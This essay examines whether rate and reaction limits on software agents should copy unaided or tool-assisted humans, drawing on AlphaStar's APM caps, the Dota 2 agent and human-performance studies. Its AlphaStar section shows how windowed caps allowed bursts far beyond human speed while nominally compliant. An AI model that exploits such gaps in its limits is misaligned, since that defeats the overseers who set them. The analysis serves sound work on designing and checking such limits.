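# Should limits on a software agent copy a human working alone or a human with tools?

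## What it means to hold a software agent to human limits

Holding a software agent to human limits means restricting a program to what a person could do in its place, for instance by capping its actions per minute or setting a minimum reaction time. Suppose an office uses an assistant program to correct customer records, and the manager tells it to work "no faster than a person". Two clerks already do this job. One opens each record, retypes the wrong field and saves it. The other writes a short script that makes the same correction across the whole file. Under the manager's rule, the program may work much faster if "a person" means the clerk with the script.

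An *agent* is a program that chooses and carries out actions in a game, a website or another software environment. A *behavioural limit* is a rule that bounds what an agent may do, regardless of its capabilities, such as how fast it acts, how many tasks it runs in parallel or what information it may look at. The *reference human* is the person, real or statistical, whose abilities set the value of such a limit. The clerk who retypes fields is an *unaided human*, meaning a person who uses only the environment's standard controls, with no automation. The clerk with the script is a *tool-assisted human*, and the same person could be both at different times. Tools include scripts, search, AI and macros (a macro is a stored sequence that turns one input by a person into several actions). They differ so much in what they add that "tool-assisted" means little until someone lists them.

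A behavioural limit restricts what an agent does, while a capability measurement estimates how well it could do without limits. An assistant that can correct the whole file in a second still has that ability when the manager limits it to a clerk's speed.

Some proposals would cap capability itself. In November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, called for limits on how smart AI may become relative to people, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. This is a different kind of rule from the manager's, but it shares a difficulty with it, because Altman wants the limits to rise "as human capabilities grow", and those capabilities grow partly because people get better tools.

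People restrain an agent that could do more for reasons that include fairness, oversight and legibility. A person who competes with the agent for a win or a concert ticket can reasonably object to losing only because a program clicks faster. An *overseer*, a person responsible for checking what an agent does and able to stop it, struggles to do either when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes. *Legibility* is how easily a person can follow what an agent did and why. It matters because people need enough information to understand a decision before they can usefully influence it, as *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) argues.

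These purposes may require different reference humans, and none of them makes human speed good in itself. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) observe in *Leveling the Playing Field* that a high rate of actions can look unfair in a game and still be what a real-world problem needs. Oversight does not always require slowing the agent either. Reichel and colleagues weigh the value of any pause against the time and human attention it takes, and note that developers can also monitor work as it proceeds or review it afterwards. A limit therefore needs a stated reason, because that reason affects every later choice.

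### From "human-like" to an enforced number

Software cannot enforce "no faster than a person" until someone turns the phrase into a number. This takes six decisions: which people to compare against, what equipment they have, which quantity to limit, which statistic of that quantity to use, what counts as one action, and how to enforce the limit.

One well-documented case is AlphaStar, an agent that the AI company DeepMind built to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command hundreds of units in real time. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note that human bodies limit how many actions per minute a player can execute, and they cap the agent at 22 non-duplicate actions per five-second window. Physical limits alone do not determine that number. The team acknowledged that no definition of fairness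 in real-time matches between people and computers is universally accepted, and it set the conditions in consultation with professional players and employees of Blizzard, the game's publisher.

The first decision is which human to use as the reference. In the office, that might be the newest clerk, a typical one or the fastest. Researchers who measure AI capability face the same choice when they recruit people for comparison. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, uses twelve high-school students, twelve PhD students and twelve IT engineers. *Seek-and-Solve* (2026), a test of reasoning from visual clues, uses six undergraduates. A limit based on one of these groups could be much higher or lower than a limit based on another.

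The next question is what tools those people can use. The clerks might have only the record form, or they might also have a way to run scripts.

Besides working at limited speed, people take time to react, see one screen at a time, and can keep only a few tasks going at once. Canaan and colleagues list seven dimensions on which a contest between a human and an AI can be unfair. Two of these, input and output, translate readily into behavioural limits. Input is what each side can perceive, and output covers the available actions and the speed and precision with which each side performs them. The other five are experience, knowledge, computing power, psychological states such as fatigue, and common sense. Each dimension is a continuum, so a designer can match an agent closely to people on one and hardly at all on another. For example, a cap on how many records the office assistant corrects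 per hour would not stop it from reading every customer's file at the same time.

Reichel and colleagues distinguish *speed*, the output per unit of time, from *pace*, the way that speed is distributed over time. An assistant that makes easy corrections quickly and then waits for approval before a risky one may finish as many records in a day as one that works at a steady rate, but the first gives its overseer a much better chance to intervene.

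A human limit also depends on which statistic it copies. Strategy-game players usually measure speed in actions per minute (APM), and a single player has many APM figures, including an average over the match, a peak during a battle and a personal best. A cap at the average forbids the bursts that the same player produces in every game, while a cap at the peak lets an agent sustain for hours a speed that a person can keep up for a few seconds.

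The length of the measuring window matters for the same reason. A *rate limit* is an enforced maximum number of actions or requests in a window of time. A limit of N actions per window of length T holds the long-run rate to N/T but allows a burst of N actions at once. Sixty actions per minute and one action per second allow the same total, but under the per-minute limit an agent may perform all sixty in the first second and then sit idle.

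The number also depends on what counts as one action. StarCraft players often repeat commands, so analysts also use *effective APM*, which leaves out redundant actions. The AlphaStar ceiling ignores duplicates too. Even so, Vinyals and colleagues say that converting between the agent's actions and the game's own APM figure is non-trivial, and that the agent's actions are hard to compare with a person's because a computer can precisely execute a different action at every step. Actions are even harder to count in the office, where one action could be a keystroke, a saved record or the launch of a script. The second clerk performs either one action or a great many, depending on which of these is counted.

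The last step is to enforce the limits. AlphaStar's actions pass through a monitoring layer that limits their rate before they reach the game. Canaan and colleagues describe two other methods. OpenAI imposed a fixed reaction time on its agent for Dota 2, a team battle game. Researchers who work with Atari games have used "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. They introduced the technique to add randomness, but it also curbs inhuman reaction speeds. No such mechanism enforces the manager's instruction to the office assistant. The instruction becomes an enforced limit once the record system, or some other layer outside the assistant, blocks actions that exceed it.

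### Equipment as a separate choice

People easily make the equipment decision without noticing it, because the word "human" seems to settle it. Canaan and colleagues cite a proposed rule for soccer matches between people and robots, under which a robot should not be able to run much faster than a human can. That means a human on foot, because the rules of soccer already exclude bicycles. Office work has no such rulebook. If the manager sets the assistant's cap from last month's activity logs, and the second clerk ran the script in one of those weeks, the "human" average includes the script's activity. The manager has then chosen a partly tool-assisted reference human and may never find out.

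The Dota 2 agent shows a different mistake, which is to copy a human's reaction time but not a human's equipment. Its reaction time was 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a person's. But it received the health and attack values of every unit in its sight as data, while a human player has to click on the units one by one. It also issued orders by specifying an ability and a target, while a human has to press keys and move a mouse imprecisely. The AI researcher Mike Cook, whose comments Canaan and colleagues report, said the agents still interrupted spells and coordinated their powers in ways that looked impossible for people. An article in the magazine Motherboard compared them to "an entire team with programmable mice and telepathy", and noted that tournaments had disqualified human players for using programmable mice. Adjusting the agent's reaction time would not fully answer that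 complaint, because it is about equipment.

In capability tests from 2026, "human" can mean a person with or without web search. Participants in *AwarenessBench* could use pen and paper, calculators, and electronic dictionaries or translation software, but the instructions classed both search engines and chatbots as AI tools and prohibited them. Participants in *Seek-and-Solve* could run limited text searches of the web to recall a specific fact, such as the location of a landmark they had already recognised, but could not use language models or reverse image search.

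*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents. Its human participants could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. The paper presents this human baseline as a response to how rare non-AI baselines are in such benchmarks. The arrangement is defensible because the aim was to match the agent's working conditions as closely as practicable, and programmers now commonly use such assistants. But the baseline still included an AI, which is good evidence that tools can become part of a human baseline without much notice.

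One remedy is to disclose the conditions under which the humans worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, requires developers that include a human baseline to state how much time the participants had and what resources they could use, such as the internet or biological design tools. The reason is that people without suitable tools or incentives may score too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The corresponding error with a behavioural limit is to set it below what an ordinary employee does with ordinary tools. The opposite error is to count tools that most people lack, which makes the limit too loose to restrain the agent.

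### Degrees of "unaided"

Listing the equipment is harder because there is no obvious baseline of working without tools. Even the first clerk, who works "by hand", uses a keyboard, copy and paste, and a search box.

Long before office software existed, the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart wrote in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963) that people who function effectively in modern culture are already considerably "augmented". He treated the working unit as a trained human together with language, artifacts (physical objects, from pencils to computers) and methods. The boundary between person and tool depends on the difficulty of the job. Someone writing a short memo may plan and compose it entirely in their head and need artifacts only to produce and distribute the copy. For a complicated memo, they also use pencil and paper to plan.

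The aids Engelbart imagined included a writing machine that would type a copy of a printed line as the writer swept a stylus along it, and a portable device that could display a dictionary definition in under three seconds. In 1963 both were speculative ways to extend the intellect. The first clerk has them as copy and paste and the search box, and the manager would still describe that clerk as working without automation.

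Tools also set the speed of the simplest manual work. For a 1962 report, Engelbart attached a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to ordinary pencil writing and typing. The brick made writing slower and less precise, anyone in a hurry had to write larger, and writing a passage twice tired an untrained arm. If every pencil weighed as much as a brick, a limit based on "human writing speed" would be lower, even though human hands and brains would be the same.

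What counts as unaided behaviour on the web is changing within a few years. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare explains in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that people can reach a website only through some combination of keyboard, screen, browser and device, and that what the industry calls "human detection" looks for the patterns people leave when they use them. The people leaving those patterns now include a chief executive whose browser summarises the news, a fan who automates a ticket purchase, and a visually impaired person who uses a screen reader. The screen reader is the hardest of these tools to place on a scale that starts from "unaided". Many of its users could not use the site at all without it, so their unaided speed is not a useful baseline.

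Chess players could try out lines of play using written notes or spare boards, although competitive rules forbid it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers have argued that such aids can form part of a person's thinking, an idea known as the extended mind. Canaan and colleagues take this idea to an absurd extreme by describing a "human versus AI" match in which one algorithm picks the moves for both sides and the human merely relays them.

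There is no point between the brick and the relay at which aid begins, so "standard controls, with no automation" is a convention. It works tolerably in a game because the publisher fixes the controls for everyone. An office needs a dated list of what counts as standard, because next year's standard software may do what the second clerk's script does now. The convention also depends on what we count as an action. Pasting a paragraph is one action if we count commands and several hundred if we count characters, so by the second count the clerk who works by hand has also been using automation.

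## Which human limits tools remove and which they leave

With a list of the equipment, a manager can work out which human limits it relaxes, because psychologists have measured many of those limits in people working without automation. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on deliberately giving machines human limits, draws on such measurements and lists the small capacity of working memory, the delay before a person can act on a second event, and the extra time people need when they have more options. An assistant program that copied all of these limits would work much like the clerk who retypes each field. The clerk with the script has the same kind of brain and hands, but some of the limits no longer restrict the work.

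Each tool relaxes only some human limits. A macro speeds up repeated edits, for example, while a search box helps with memory. The limits to consider separately here are speed, parallelism, memory, reaction time and judgement.

### Speed

Work on a screen is mostly pointing and typing. Pointing follows Fitts's law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954. In the form that researchers now use, the time t to reach and select a target is

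t = a + b × log₂(d/w + 1)

where d is the distance to the target, w is its width, and a and b are constants that depend on the person and the device. The logarithm gives the difficulty of the movement in bits.

Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, had 48 experienced computer users click on circular targets at five levels of difficulty. With a mouse and a ring of eight targets, the average selection took between 0.66 and 1.06 seconds, and the best-fitting line for the time in seconds was 0.28 + 0.19 × difficulty. An icon 1 cm wide and 15 cm away has a difficulty of log₂ 16, or 4 bits, so the line predicts 1.04 seconds. Moving the icon to a distance of 7 cm saves only 0.19 seconds.

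The same people also tried a headband that moves the pointer using muscle and eye signals, and they took 8 to 19 seconds per target. They had far less practice with the headband, which may explain part of the gap, but much of their speed still depended on the equipment, as it did with Engelbart's brick.

People press a button much faster when they do not have to aim. In *Effects of low-frequency stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus on movement*, a study of Parkinson's disease, a comparison group of ten healthy adults with a mean age of 57 tapped one key as fast as they could for 30 seconds. They averaged 162 taps, or 5.4 per second.

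Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) report the largest of these typing experiments in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*. They asked 168,960 volunteers to memorise English sentences one at a time and type each as quickly and accurately as possible. The volunteers averaged about 52 words per minute, with 239 milliseconds between keystrokes. The slowest tenth typed fewer than about 26 words per minute, and the fastest individuals typed 120 or more. The volunteers came from a typing-test website and 72% had taken a typing course, so typical office workers may well be slower. If every keystroke counts as an action, the average volunteer performed about 250 actions per minute.

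At these rates, if each correction needs three clicks of about a second each and ten keystrokes, it takes 5.4 seconds, and the first clerk needs 90 minutes without a pause to correct a thousand records. The second clerk replaces all that pointing and typing with a script launched once. Fitts's law still applies to the launch, but it no longer affects how many records change. The second clerk still needs time to write the script, check it and deal with the records it cannot handle.

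That remaining time depends on how fast a person can decide what should happen. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. An expert typist reaches this rate by typing about ten characters per second, each carrying only about one bit because English is so predictable.

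Slow fingers do not seem to cause this limit. Competitors who solve a Rubik's Cube blindfolded study it first and then solve it from memory. In one record attempt, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the competitor took in about 12 bits per second before making a move.

The estimate depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, while pressing the same key slightly harder does not. The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand or walk would give a vastly higher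 rate, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Office work is mostly conscious, so the objection matters little here. A bigger problem with using the estimate as a limit is that the rate varies widely by activity. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

Tools can multiply what a person gets done without raising this rate. Zheng and Meister describe a paralysed person who directs a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken words while the machine works out the movements. A clerk who picks one of 1,024 equally likely scripts makes a 10-bit choice, which takes about one second by their estimate, and the script may then perform a million actions.

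### Parallelism

Experiments suggest that people cannot do several things at once, even though they seem to when they talk while driving or read on an exercise bicycle. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews experiments on the *psychological refractory period*, in which a participant responds to one signal and then to another that follows shortly after. As the gap between the signals shrinks, the response to the second signal slows, often by several hundred milliseconds. At short gaps, presenting the second signal 50 milliseconds earlier can add nearly 50 milliseconds to the reaction time, so the person responds hardly any sooner.

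Pashler attributes the delay to a bottleneck between perception and action. People can perceive one signal while they are still acting on another, but they choose responses one at a time, so the sooner the second signal arrives, the longer it waits. The delay also appears when people answer one signal by voice and the other with a foot, so clumsy hands don't explain it. It nearly disappears when the first signal needs no response, so distraction alone doesn't explain it either.

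Other psychologists think people can choose two responses at the same time but share a limited capacity between them, or that they deliberately queue the choices to avoid mixing them up. The disagreement matters more for theories of the mind than for a behavioural limit, because on all of these accounts a person who faces two decisions at once responds more slowly.

Changing from one kind of task to another causes its own delay. In *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* (Hirsch, Koch and Bock, 2026), 44 people classified digits as odd or even and letters as vowels or consonants, with 50 milliseconds to two seconds between items. The second answer was slower after short gaps and also when the task had changed. Changing tasks added about the same delay at every gap, which suggests that selecting a task and selecting a response are separate steps.

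In *The impact of food stimuli and fasting on cognitive control*, switching tasks added 67 milliseconds to a task about food and 168 to a task about digits. *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching?* notes that part of this delay often remains even when people have advance warning and a long time to prepare. These tasks are very small, and a clerk who returns to a complicated complaint after an interruption probably loses far more time, but experiments like these do not measure that loss.

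A scheduler starts programs at set times, and a batch job works through a list of commands without supervision. With both, a clerk can set up twenty jobs one after another and let the computer run them at the same time. The clerk still makes decisions one at a time, but this no longer limits how many jobs can be in progress.

The clerk becomes the bottleneck again when jobs raise questions that the clerk must answer. Suppose N jobs each raise r questions per hour, and each question takes the clerk s hours. The clerk can keep up only if N × r × s is at most 1. At six questions per job per hour and one minute per question, the clerk can handle at most ten jobs, even while doing nothing else. This limit doesn't apply to jobs that raise no questions. Anyone who wants to cap an agent's parallel tasks at the level of "a person with a scheduler" therefore has to know how often the person's jobs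 need attention.

### Memory

Working memory is what a person can keep in mind and use over a few seconds. The psychologist George Miller suggested in the 1950s that it holds about seven items. Nelson Cowan later proposed about four *chunks*, or meaningful groups. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks to someone who recognises each group.

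How many items people recall depends on how well an experiment stops them from using strategies such as silent repetition and grouping. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan prevented participants from silently repeating the words they had to remember. Participants recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a familiar pair. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* gives Cowan's limit as 4 ± 1 items when grouping and long-term memory contribute as little as possible.

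The number of items people can recall also depends on the kind of item. In the experiments that *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* summarises, people recalled around eight digits and nearly six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains that researchers still disagree about how to define and measure the resource behind these limits, so four is only a reasonable central estimate.

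Notes and search relax the limit on memory by storing information outside the head. A clerk can write down an address and read it years later, or find one customer among millions without remembering where the record is. The clerk still has to remember that the note exists, or think of the right search term.

Search gives a clerk access to a nearly unlimited store of records, but a clerk who looks for duplicate customers by eye can still keep only a few records in mind at a time. A script that sorts the file and compares neighbouring entries removes this second limit, because nobody has to keep the records in mind. A limit on how much an agent may "hold in memory" could therefore refer to how many records it can access or how many it can compare at once.

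### Reaction time

Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand. Each person pressed a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on either side of a screen, and repeated this 120 times. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the measured monitor and mouse delays of about 18 milliseconds. People slowed by about half a millisecond per year of age.

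That correction is small because the team chose fast equipment. Computer hardware and software can add as much as 100 milliseconds to a measured reaction time, which may help explain why earlier large studies reported averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds. A human reaction time copied from a published study may therefore include equipment delay, such as that of an old monitor.

In this test there was only one possible response. *Hick's law*, after the psychologist William Edmund Hick, describes what happens when there are more:

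reaction time = a + b × log₂(n)

where n is the number of equally likely options. Hick's participants watched lamps that lit up in random order and pressed the key that belonged to each. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains, the straight-line relation implies that people gain information at a constant rate, however many options there are. Zheng and Meister put that rate at about 5 bits per second, or 0.2 seconds per bit. Going from two options to eight adds two bits and therefore about 0.4 seconds.

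Measured times for choosing among four options are much longer than Woods and colleagues' figure. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* cites one large study with a mean of 556 milliseconds and another, of 56-year-olds, with a mean of 728 milliseconds. Age explains only a small part of the difference, and timing errors in the equipment may explain some of the rest.

The fixed 200-millisecond reaction time of OpenAI's Dota 2 agent matches the corrected average of Woods and colleagues' youngest group, aged 18 to 24. But those people only had to press one button when something appeared, while a Dota player has to choose what to do. So 200 milliseconds is realistic for a human noticing an event, but probably much too fast for deciding how to respond.

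A *trigger* is a rule that starts an action when a condition becomes true, such as buying a ticket when the price falls below a set amount. It removes the person's reaction time, because they chose the response in advance, but the software's own delay remains. A trigger that checks the price once a minute responds after 30 seconds on average, which is slower than a person watching the screen, but it also works while the person is asleep. An alert is weaker because it only tells the person that the price has fallen and leaves them to react at human speed. Neither tool helps with an event that nobody anticipated.

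### Judgement

There is no standard figure for judgement comparable to 231 milliseconds. The nearest laboratory measure is of how fast people can make very simple decisions. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a display was and how long participants saw it, and used the accuracy of their answers to estimate a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second. This does not measure whether someone will make a sensible decision on a refund. As for how people work through harder problems, Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

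Ordinary scripts, batch jobs and triggers let a clerk act faster than an unaided colleague, but they do not improve the clerk's judgement. They carry out decisions that someone made earlier. The second clerk may have decided that a letter O among the digits of a customer number is a typing error and should become a zero. The script applies that decision to every record, including any in which the O was correct. A clerk with these tools can therefore spread one bad decision across the whole file before noticing it.

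Chess engines and AI models can propose decisions about cases their users have never considered. An engine recommends a move in a new position, and a language model can read a new complaint and propose a refund. Users still choose what to ask for and whether to accept the answer, but accepting it may be a formality if they lack the time or skill to check it.

The boundary is somewhat blurry, because a long script can produce results its author didn't expect. One rough test is whether the author could have worked out the result for a particular case from the written rules. That is easy for the customer numbers, but the practical way to find out what a language model will output about a complaint is to run the model.

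### Otto's notebook

Perhaps familiar tools are part of the person, in which case "human" already includes them. Clark and Chalmers make the best-known argument for this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, gets there by looking up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. They say that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

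In "The Extended Mind," Clark and Chalmers treat Otto's notebook as part of his mind, but they do not extend this to every tool. Otto always has the notebook with him, can find things in it easily, trusts it automatically, and accepted the information when he wrote it down. They also discuss Tetris players, who rotate falling pieces on the screen to see where they fit. They cite estimates that this takes about 0.3 seconds, while rotating a piece mentally takes about one second.

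The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work that a tool can be connected to someone's thinking without being part of it. They joke that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also point out that notebooks do not work like human memory. People remember the beginning and end of a list best and group items into chunks, but notebook entries show neither effect.

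Clark replied to the joke about the pencil that a single neuron does not think either. A part can contribute to thinking through its role in the whole system, even if it does not think by itself. This is a good answer, though it leaves open how closely a part must be connected to the system. Clark also replied that an alien could remember things without having the quirks of human memory.

Both sides can accept that Otto's notebook and Inga's memory have different limits, which is the more useful point for setting a behavioural limit. The notebook isn't limited to four chunks, but Otto needs time to turn the pages. Even if the notebook is part of Otto, whoever sets a limit that copies "a human" still has to choose whether to copy Otto or Inga. Clark and Chalmers's conditions do not settle this, because they concern how closely someone relies on a tool. A notes file and a favourite macro might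 both meet them, although one extends storage and the other increases speed. Adams and Aizawa's view also gives a manager no reason to take away a clerk's notebook, because equipment can be part of a job without being part of anyone's mind.

### Tools against limits

Even two simple toolsets cannot be ranked from weak to strong on a single scale. A clerk with macros edits faster than a clerk with notes and search but remembers less, so neither has looser limits overall. An actions-per-minute cap for "a person with search" would be about the same as for an unaided person, so it would not reflect what search adds. A cap for "a person with macros" would depend on how long the macros are.

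The table treats each toolset separately, but people usually combine them. Its last column covers AI models that only give advice. A person whose AI model also carries out the work has few of the five limits left, and an agent held to that person's standard would hardly be restrained.

| Limit | Unaided person | Macros and scripts | Scheduled batch jobs | Notes and search | Triggers | AI model that only advises |
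|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 1 second per aimed click; about 52 words typed per minute | Removed for steps written in advance | Removed for listed commands | Remains for editing | Removed for the chosen response | Remains for carrying out the advice |
| Parallelism | Chooses one response at a time | Mostly remains | Removed until jobs need answers | Remains | Removed for watching known conditions | Remains for the person's own decisions |
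| Memory | About four chunks | Removed for comparisons the script makes | Removed for the order of steps | Removed for storage; remains for comparison | Removed for remembering when to act | Relaxed when the model summarises or compares |
| Reaction time | About 0.2 seconds for one response; over 0.5 seconds for a choice of four | Remains for starting the script | Removed for events at known times | Remains | Removed for foreseen events | Remains, plus the wait for advice |
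| Judgement | No standard figure | Remains; the script repeats an earlier decision | Remains; the job repeats an earlier decision | Remains, with more information | Remains; the trigger repeats an earlier decision | Model proposes new decisions; the person accepts or rejects them |

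## How AlphaStar's speed cap was set from human players

DeepMind set limits on AlphaStar's speed twice in about a year. It based the first limits on figures for human players, but the agent still won battles in ways no human could. The second limits were much tighter. DeepMind released recordings of the games both times, so outsiders could compare the agent's speed with human players'.

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players build bases and armies without taking turns. Workers gather the resources needed for buildings, more workers and fighting units. A player who loses every building loses the game, and a match lasts roughly ten minutes. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, and professionals usually specialise in one. Players see only one screenful of the map in detail, so a player directing a battle often cannot watch their own base. A player with the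 smaller army can still win a battle by ordering units individually, which takes many quick commands.

That is why players care about actions per minute (APM), but Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*, an article in a wiki about the original StarCraft, says there is no standard algorithm for counting them. One popular program counts selecting a unit, ordering it to move and pressing a hotkey, but not clicking on the small overview map. Another calculates effective APM by leaving out orders the player cannot afford, selections with no command after them, and very fast repetition. The article calls this a strong assumption, because repeating a command on a slow connection makes it more likely to get through.

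Pointless commands can greatly inflate a player's actions per minute (APM). Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, describes playing two matches against the game's built-in opponent. Korzekwa averaged 50 APM when playing normally and 130 when adding pointless commands, and did about equally well in both matches.

### The first caps

AlphaStar played its first professional opponents privately in December 2018, always as Protoss. It first beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0, but TLO normally plays Zerg and had to play Protoss. A week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist, also 5–0. DeepMind broadcast the matches on 24 January 2019.

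Four limits applied to the agent at once, and the software dropped any action that exceeded them. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, said the values were "taken from human statistics".

| Window | Cap in APM | Actions allowed in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019) explains that DeepMind consulted professionals about the limits and wanted them to reflect both average speed and short bursts.

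But even the shortest window, 600 APM over five seconds, allowed 50 actions, and all 50 could fall within one second, a rate of 3,000 APM. The agent could repeat this burst every ten seconds without breaking any of the four limits, since that makes at most 100 actions in 15 seconds, 150 in 30 seconds and 300 in a minute. By comparison, the adults in the tapping experiment managed 5.4 taps per second on one key.

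AlphaStar's displayed APM reached 900 and sometimes 1,500 during the broadcast, according to Irpan. The agent may have acted in bursts within a window, or the display may have counted some actions more than once while the caps did not. DeepMind said that the game could count one action by a later version of AlphaStar as up to three. If the same ratio held in January, an agent acting at 600 APM by DeepMind's count could show up to 1,800 on the screen.

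### Key repeat in the human average

The January announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), included a graph of each player's actions per minute (APM). AlphaStar averaged 277, MaNa 390 and TLO 678. The news article *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* repeated these averages, rounding AlphaStar's to 280, and explained that DeepMind had restricted the agent to keep it in line with professionals.

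Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added a clarification to the graph. It explained that TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys and key bindings that remove units from one saved group and add them to another. DeepMind also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM were sometimes higher than either player's.

Rapid fire relies on *key repeat*. If you hold down a letter in a word processor, the computer types it once, pauses briefly and then types it repeatedly. A StarCraft player who holds down the key for a command gets a similar stream of commands. Korzekwa notes that someone who changes their computer and keyboard settings can get more than 100 repeats per second, or 6,000 APM. At that rate, holding a key for a third of a second produces over 30 actions with one finger movement.

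TLO's average of 678 actions per minute was therefore partly a result of his equipment, and the graph compared AlphaStar with a human using a repeating keyboard. As Irpan points out, MaNa's average is a better guide to professional speed. It was still higher than AlphaStar's, so without TLO the graph would still show a human acting faster on average, but the agent would look much less restrained.

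It is less clear whether key repeat also raised the caps. In its announcement, DeepMind does not name the players whose statistics it used or describe their keyboards. TLO advised the team, but that does not show that DeepMind based the limits on his figures.

Effective APM, which filters out pointless actions, would not necessarily solve the problem. Korzekwa describes a ten-second stretch in which Serral, a top Zerg player, took about 100 actions. Roughly a third came from holding down a key to turn a group of larvae into fighting units. Each of those repeats produced something useful, so the filter should keep them, and the figure would still include the keyboard's effect.

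### Speed in battle

Averages over a whole game also don't show when a player acts quickly. Korzekwa found that in AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, AlphaStar had a lower average than MaNa (180 APM against 270) and a lower five-second peak (495 against 615). But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching between saved groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game.

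To find out how fast people are in battle, Korzekwa asked StarCraft players on Reddit which professionals were exceptionally fast and found 51 tournament replays featuring them. Only 15 were used, because some files no longer opened, others repeated players or maps, and a few were not needed. For each player, Korzekwa recorded the three highest five-second peaks in speed and checked whether the player was fighting at the time, then added two to four more stretches of combat. Korzekwa analyzed the five games between AlphaStar and MaNa in a similar way.

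The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. A few combat peaks were much higher, but these tended to include repeated clicks or orders to produce new units, so Korzekwa could not say with confidence that anyone exceeded 400 to 450 APM through fighting alone.

AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and more than 500 on six of them. Even in the game where it needed the least speed, it peaked at just under 500 APM. One human professional in the sample won with a combat peak of only 215 APM.

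Fitts's law plausibly explains the difference between human speeds in and out of combat. A player can order a dozen new units by pressing or holding one key, but in a battle they often have to point at small, moving targets. AlphaStar gave orders by sending game coordinates and the identities of units instead of moving a mouse, so precise orders did not slow it down in the same way.

This suggests that 600 APM over five seconds was a reasonable estimate of how fast professionals can act during routine work at their base, but not during a fight, which AlphaStar could save its actions for. A cap based on an accurate human figure can still be too loose if the agent can use its allowance on tasks that people do more slowly.

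Korzekwa lists several possible errors in the analysis. A few Reddit users and friends suggested the players, and Korzekwa, who is not an expert player, judged by eye what counted as combat. The software could misplace events by a few seconds, which matters because each measurement lasts only five seconds, a somewhat arbitrary length. It also left out some actions, including camera movements. These problems make the exact ranges uncertain. But choosing unusually fast professionals should have made AlphaStar's advantage look smaller, so these errors probably do not account for the difference.

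Korzekwa also proposes choosing a cap by finding the lowest peak speed at which a professional can still win at the highest level. For combat, that would give a figure near 215 APM, about a third of the 600 that DeepMind allowed over five seconds. DeepMind's figure also comes from professional players, but it is close to their fastest speed.

### Whether speed won the matches

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions, and not because of its click rate, reaction time or wider view of the map. Its average APM was lower than its opponents', and it took 350 milliseconds on average to act on what it observed. It could see everything visible to its units at once, while people have to move a camera around the map, but a version trained to use a camera became almost as strong on DeepMind's internal rating scale.

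The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The camera experiment changed what the agent could see, so it shows little about the effect of clicking speed. It also measured the agent's strength only against other agents. MaNa then beat a camera version in a live match during the January broadcast, but that version had trained for only seven days, so its loss does not show that the wider view had been decisive.

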